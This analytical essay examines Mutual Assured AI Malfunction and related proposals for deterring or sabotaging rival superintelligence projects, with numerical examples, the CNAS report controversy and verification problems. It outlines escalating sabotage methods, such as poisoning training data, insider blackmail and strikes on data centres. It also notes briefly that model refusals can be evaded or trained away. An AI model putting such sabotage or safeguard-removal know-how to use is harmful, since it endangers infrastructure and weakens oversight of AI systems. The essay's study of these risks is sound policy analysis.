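A state cannot frighten a rival with a capability the rival has never heard of, and even a rumour may not be enough. Suppose a target would lose 30 by conceding and 100 if attacked, and trusts that it will be safe if it concedes. If it refuses, it expects a 90% chance of attack if the challenger can disarm it and a 5% chance otherwise. If it is sure the challenger can disarm it, it concedes, because refusing carries an expected loss of 90. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of this, it puts the overall risk of attack at 13.5% and refuses, because its expected loss is then only 13.5.

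The challenger could offer proof, but the proof might destroy the advantage, a problem Japan also had with Russia in 1904. A list of the rival's submarine positions would be very convincing, but within hours the submarines would be somewhere else and the rival's navy would be working out how the challenger had found them. A flaw in a command network is even harder to use for coercion, because the rival may be able to repair it as soon as it knows what to look for.

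Pimpale compares hiding the capability with announcing it. Secrecy gives the rival less time to develop countermeasures, and the challenger could even disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, in violation of the Outer Space Treaty. But the challenger can gain from a secret capability only by using it, which means starting a nuclear war that it might not survive. Announcing the capability might persuade the rival to give in without a fight, but would also reveal what the rival needs to defend against.

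An ultimatum could also cause the challenger to lose its ability to disarm the target, because a disarming strike works best without warning. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases. Suppose the challenger can destroy 99% of the weapons at their bases but only 90% of those that have dispersed. If an ultimatum leads the target to disperse 100 of its 200 weapons, the expected number of survivors rises from two to 11, and the chance that none survives falls from 13% to about one in 100,000.

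Some advantages would last even after a rival learned of them. A state with tens of thousands of working interceptors could display them and let its rival watch the tests, leaving the rival to rely mainly on decoys or smuggled bombs. But it could hardly build so many in secret. AI software is easier to hide and harder to count than missiles, which makes relative strength harder to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two states could disagree about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win.

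A rival that sees the capability coming can also attack before the capability is ready. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests states might risk nuclear war to prevent a threat to their sovereignty. Katzke and Futerman think states might try to keep such a conflict limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would make the threat of attack explicit to deter one another from seeking dominance.

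## Threats to strike AI projects before a rival gets ahead

A state that is falling behind in AI has to make its threats early, because they may have little effect once its rival has superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. MAIM is partly a prediction that great powers will sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them, and partly advice on how to keep that sabotage from turning into a war.

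### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to fear a rival building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, other states may end up at its mercy, and if the rival loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their own successors without human help. A lead of a few months might then grow too fast for anyone to catch up, and the leader could not commit in advance not to exploit it.

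The state that is behind would escalate in steps. It would begin with espionage, reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones. It would then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or blackmailed insiders to corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI disappoints and nobody is sure why. After that, it would launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then use missiles or bombs. Finally, it would threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary.

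They also propose ways to keep the ladder stable. Governments would explain the steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and stop smugglers from supplying chips to reckless regimes. They would leave their biggest data centres exposed to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Burying a data centre would be difficult anyway, since construction could take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

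A threat meant to keep a company from starting a recursion is deterrence. If the company has already started one, the threat has to make it stop, which is compellence and usually harder.

### Where the red line is

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line: the target cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the other side can see when it is crossed, and both sides know where it is. Abecassis thinks all three are hard to meet under MAIM. A model that a company trains to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research, and even its developers cannot reliably predict how good.

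A state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues argue that the large role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, yet no government has treated it as grounds for sabotage.

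Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials and many developers when it released its R1 model in January 2025. A government could also see another country stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence.

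An example with invented numbers shows how bad the second kind of error could be. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a government that attacked every flagged project would usually hit a harmless one.

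Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They expect a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

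The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion would happen inside a company's computers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that governments can clarify a vague line through talks and, if those fail, through small acts of sabotage. But sabotage clarifies the line only if the target knows who did it and why, and covert sabotage is meant to hide both.

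Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But to respect that line, a country would have to give up most advanced AI, not just the final step.

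### Stopping a project or slowing it

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

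Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily. States could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looks less encouraging now than in 2025, since Iran still has its enriched uranium after repeated bombing. An AI developer could preserve even more, because a trained model is a set of files. If the company has kept a copy elsewhere, bombing a data centre destroys the computers but not the model.

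Still, a delay might be all the attacker needs, because the danger comes from the gap between the two sides. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025. If sabotage delayed the United States by nine months, it would be three months behind China. A commenter on their article argued that stealing a model could also narrow the gap, without destroying anything. But a country that lost its lead to sabotage would have the same motive to sabotage its rival.

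Critics at the RAND Corporation, led by Iskander Rehman, argued that a state would lose roughly as much by giving up its AI project as it would in an attack on the project, so it might as well carry on. In the rule for conceding, the damage *D* would equal the cost of conceding *C*. The challenger would have to threaten more than the project to make the target concede, which is why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment, with a greater risk of war.

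The best part of Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is that the challenger could also ask for less. In their proposal, the challenger would threaten a strike only over especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and leave ordinary development alone. Suppose the whole project is worth 100 to its owner, who would lose only 30 by giving up the recursion. If the owner sees a 60% chance of losing the project if it refuses and a 10% chance if it complies, it should accept any demand that takes away less than 50, including this one.

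Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a rival would disrupt a threatening project even if no one had attacked first. In Schelling's terms, that would be brute force, which works without any concession from the target. But the attack has to succeed, so the doubts about sabotage matter more if the rival is relying on the attack itself rather than on fear of it.

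### Would the challenger risk nuclear war?

Attacks on AI projects might themselves be deterrable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be far more dangerous than a cyberattack. China's missiles that can reach the American mainland are built for nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one heading for a data centre in Texas could not tell that it carried ordinary explosives.

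How much risk a government would accept depends heavily on how sure it is about the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders assign a loss of 60 to American domination and 100 to nuclear war, and think an attack would halve the chance of domination. If they put that chance at 10%, they should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 3%. If they put it at 80%, they should accept a risk of up to about 32%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a threat that nobody believes today could suddenly become credible if new evidence made the danger seem more likely.

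Wildeford and Delaney also argue that governments regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND critics' description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. That is a reasonable moral argument, but it does not make the threat safer, because the leading state would be deciding how to retaliate and is unlikely to agree. Iran's attacks on data centres this year have made bombing them seem less outlandish, although the ones it hit were in Gulf states that have no nuclear weapons.

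Writing later for IAPS, Oscar Delaney gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. He gave a 60% chance that, if China does expect this, it will attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The product of these three estimates is about 25%, which he takes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

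By his own definitions, though, the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that China attacks and the United States gives in. That leaves a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not give in. Many of those attacks would presumably be cyberattacks that never lead to war, but a 17% chance of an unresolved conflict between nuclear powers would still be alarming. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance that the United States gives in would rise to 51%.

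### What giving in would involve

A government that accepted MAIM's terms would have to halt any recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI themselves, let inspectors or spies see enough to satisfy its rivals, and leave its data centres open to attack. The US government would first have to control the companies that do most of the country's AI development. A president would also have to defend the decision against accusations of giving in to blackmail.

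The target would also want something in return. If the American projects stopped while China's continued, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI. Both sides could then describe the deal as a joint slowdown, and neither would have to admit it had backed down. Kennedy and Khrushchev also found it easier to settle when each gave something up.

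Leaving data centres exposed is harder to justify if the rival's promise is weak. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States protects its data centres, conceals its progress and commits to massive retaliation. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the country's AI industry more resilient, and draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

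Missiles that can survive an attack make both sides less tempted to strike first, and a resilient AI industry might do the same. But a protected missile threatens a rival only if someone launches it, whereas a protected superintelligence project could make the rival's own missiles useless. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect other states to see protecting such a project as a sign of hostile intent. Resilience looks like the better policy if rivals don't expect the first superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage.

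### What the CNAS report recommended

Discussion of strikes on AI projects reached a wider public in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented bombing as the advice of a former Obama administration official, but it is not among the report's nine recommendations. The closest recommendation is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks.

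Stokes does discuss bombing as an option. TechRadar quotes him as ranking kinetic attacks last, after infiltration and cyberattack, as the choice that would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". At an online event a week after publication, he said that the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The headlines presented contingency planning as a proposal, but the planning still gives Beijing reason to worry.

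The rest of the report is more cautious than either side's coverage of it. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. He wants Washington to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to put AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. The two countries' leaders discussed AI at their meeting in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on it.

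The Communist Party newspaper Global Times responded angrily. Its opinion piece *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that CNAS's ideas could become official policy as its staff moved into government. It also noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. The piece does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but it suggests how easily a hypothetical option can sound like a threat. If Chinese officials believe such a strike is possible, they have a reason to hide or protect their data centres, which MAIM's proponents want both sides to avoid.

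### How a leader could reassure its rivals

The leading state could instead try to make a preventive attack seem unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, even if it could. They discuss signals that require a sacrifice and steps that would leave the United States unable to destroy its rivals, and they find a weakness in every measure.

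| Measure | How it might reassure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular talks | Breaking its word would hurt the country's reputation, and talks reveal changes in its aims | Words are cheap, and voters may not mind a broken promise to an enemy |
| Officials known for restraint | They seem less likely to order an attack | Great power may change them, and others will replace them |
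| Rules on sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI models should behave | The models would refuse to help destroy another state | Users can often get round refusals |
| Chips that block dangerous abilities | The AI could not design certain weapons | The technology may be years away, and general research skills can also produce weapons |
| Closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | More people would know about new AI-designed weapons | The new rules could suggest that such weapons are coming |
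| A bigger role for Congress | A president could not easily attack alone | An attack without soldiers that lasts a few days may escape the legal definition of a conflict |
| Assets held by a third party, such as AI chips in another country | The United States would lose them if it attacked | It might seize them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | They could not start a war | They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and either side might fool their sensors |
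| Automatic damage to important American assets after an American first strike | An attack would bring its own punishment | A false alarm or an enemy's trick could set it off |

A promise will restrain an aggressive government only if it would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain by dominating its rivals, and that gain could be enormous. The damage to its reputation is unlikely to be nearly as large, since a state that dominates the world no longer has to care much what others think. Spending money up front does not make the promise more credible either. An aggressive government has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to pay for a few quiet years, because it plans to attack at the end of them.

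A second difficulty, according to Patell and Guest, is that American intentions may change. A rival may trust the current president completely and still fear the next one, or fear what the current one would become after gaining so much power. A concession that removes the rival's only chance to act has to be safe for the rival in all of these cases.

Complete trust may not be necessary, however. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the United States dominated it and 40 in a war to prevent this, so it attacks only if it puts the chance of domination above 40%. It estimates an 80% chance that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, an 80% chance that the United States gets there first and a 70% chance that it would then use the advantage. Multiplied together, these give about a 45% chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If American promises reduced the last figure to 60%, the chance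 of domination would fall to about 38% and the rival would wait. Weak measures can matter when a government is close to the threshold for attacking, which is why Patell and Guest recommend using several at once.

A few of these ideas have precedents. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Destroying a country's own AI chips after a first strike would follow the same design, though no government has accepted such a penalty on its own defences.

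### Verification

Both MAIM and restraint depend on each side being able to check what the other is doing. Inspections could make threats more accurate. In the earlier example, if inspections cut false alarms from 10% of harmless projects to 1%, the share of alarms that were real would rise from about a third to 83%. Inspections would also make it safer to comply, because a state that had stopped a dangerous project could prove it and have less reason to fear being attacked by mistake.

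According to Patell and Guest, a rival checking American restraint would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to help destroy it, and that there are no others. The first is hard to confirm because anyone with access to a model's files can cheaply undo its training to refuse, so a model that passes an inspection may be different a day later. Ruling out other systems could require tracking large numbers of chips across the country. Even a safe model might help to build a successor without the same limits.

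A company will not want inspectors to learn how to build its best model, and Arnold warns that the same access could help a rival catch up or overtake it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code on site and report only whether a facility is following the rules. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist and may not arrive before they are needed. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting AI, which one of them might have built or tampered with.

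Counting chips may not work forever either. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend MAIM to last for decades, and want states to use the standoff to develop better verification. The time gained through sabotage is therefore useful only if governments use it to build something that can replace the threat.

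### Whether leaders would act in time

Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still only a possibility, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. Destroying the rival's programme might also be impossible. But leaders might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if they could see that the other side's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

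Wildeford and Delaney had raised a similar doubt about whether governments would recognise the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. That makes espionage and preparation likely, but a head of government would still have to order an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about China reaching AGI first. How seriously participants considered destabilising responses depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. They wanted the American government to be able to assess that gain quickly.

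China may be slower than the United States to become alarmed. Delaney notes that influential people there are more likely to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build it, but they argue that talk of a race, much of it from American technology companies, could push China into one. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

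Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three dangers in an AI race, along with losing to a rival and losing control of the AI itself. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to attack a rival over it, but it also has no reason to negotiate limits or fund safety research. If it changes its mind only when a rival's AI systems are already improving themselves, it will have to decide within months whether to attack, with no agreed red lines and no inspectors in place.
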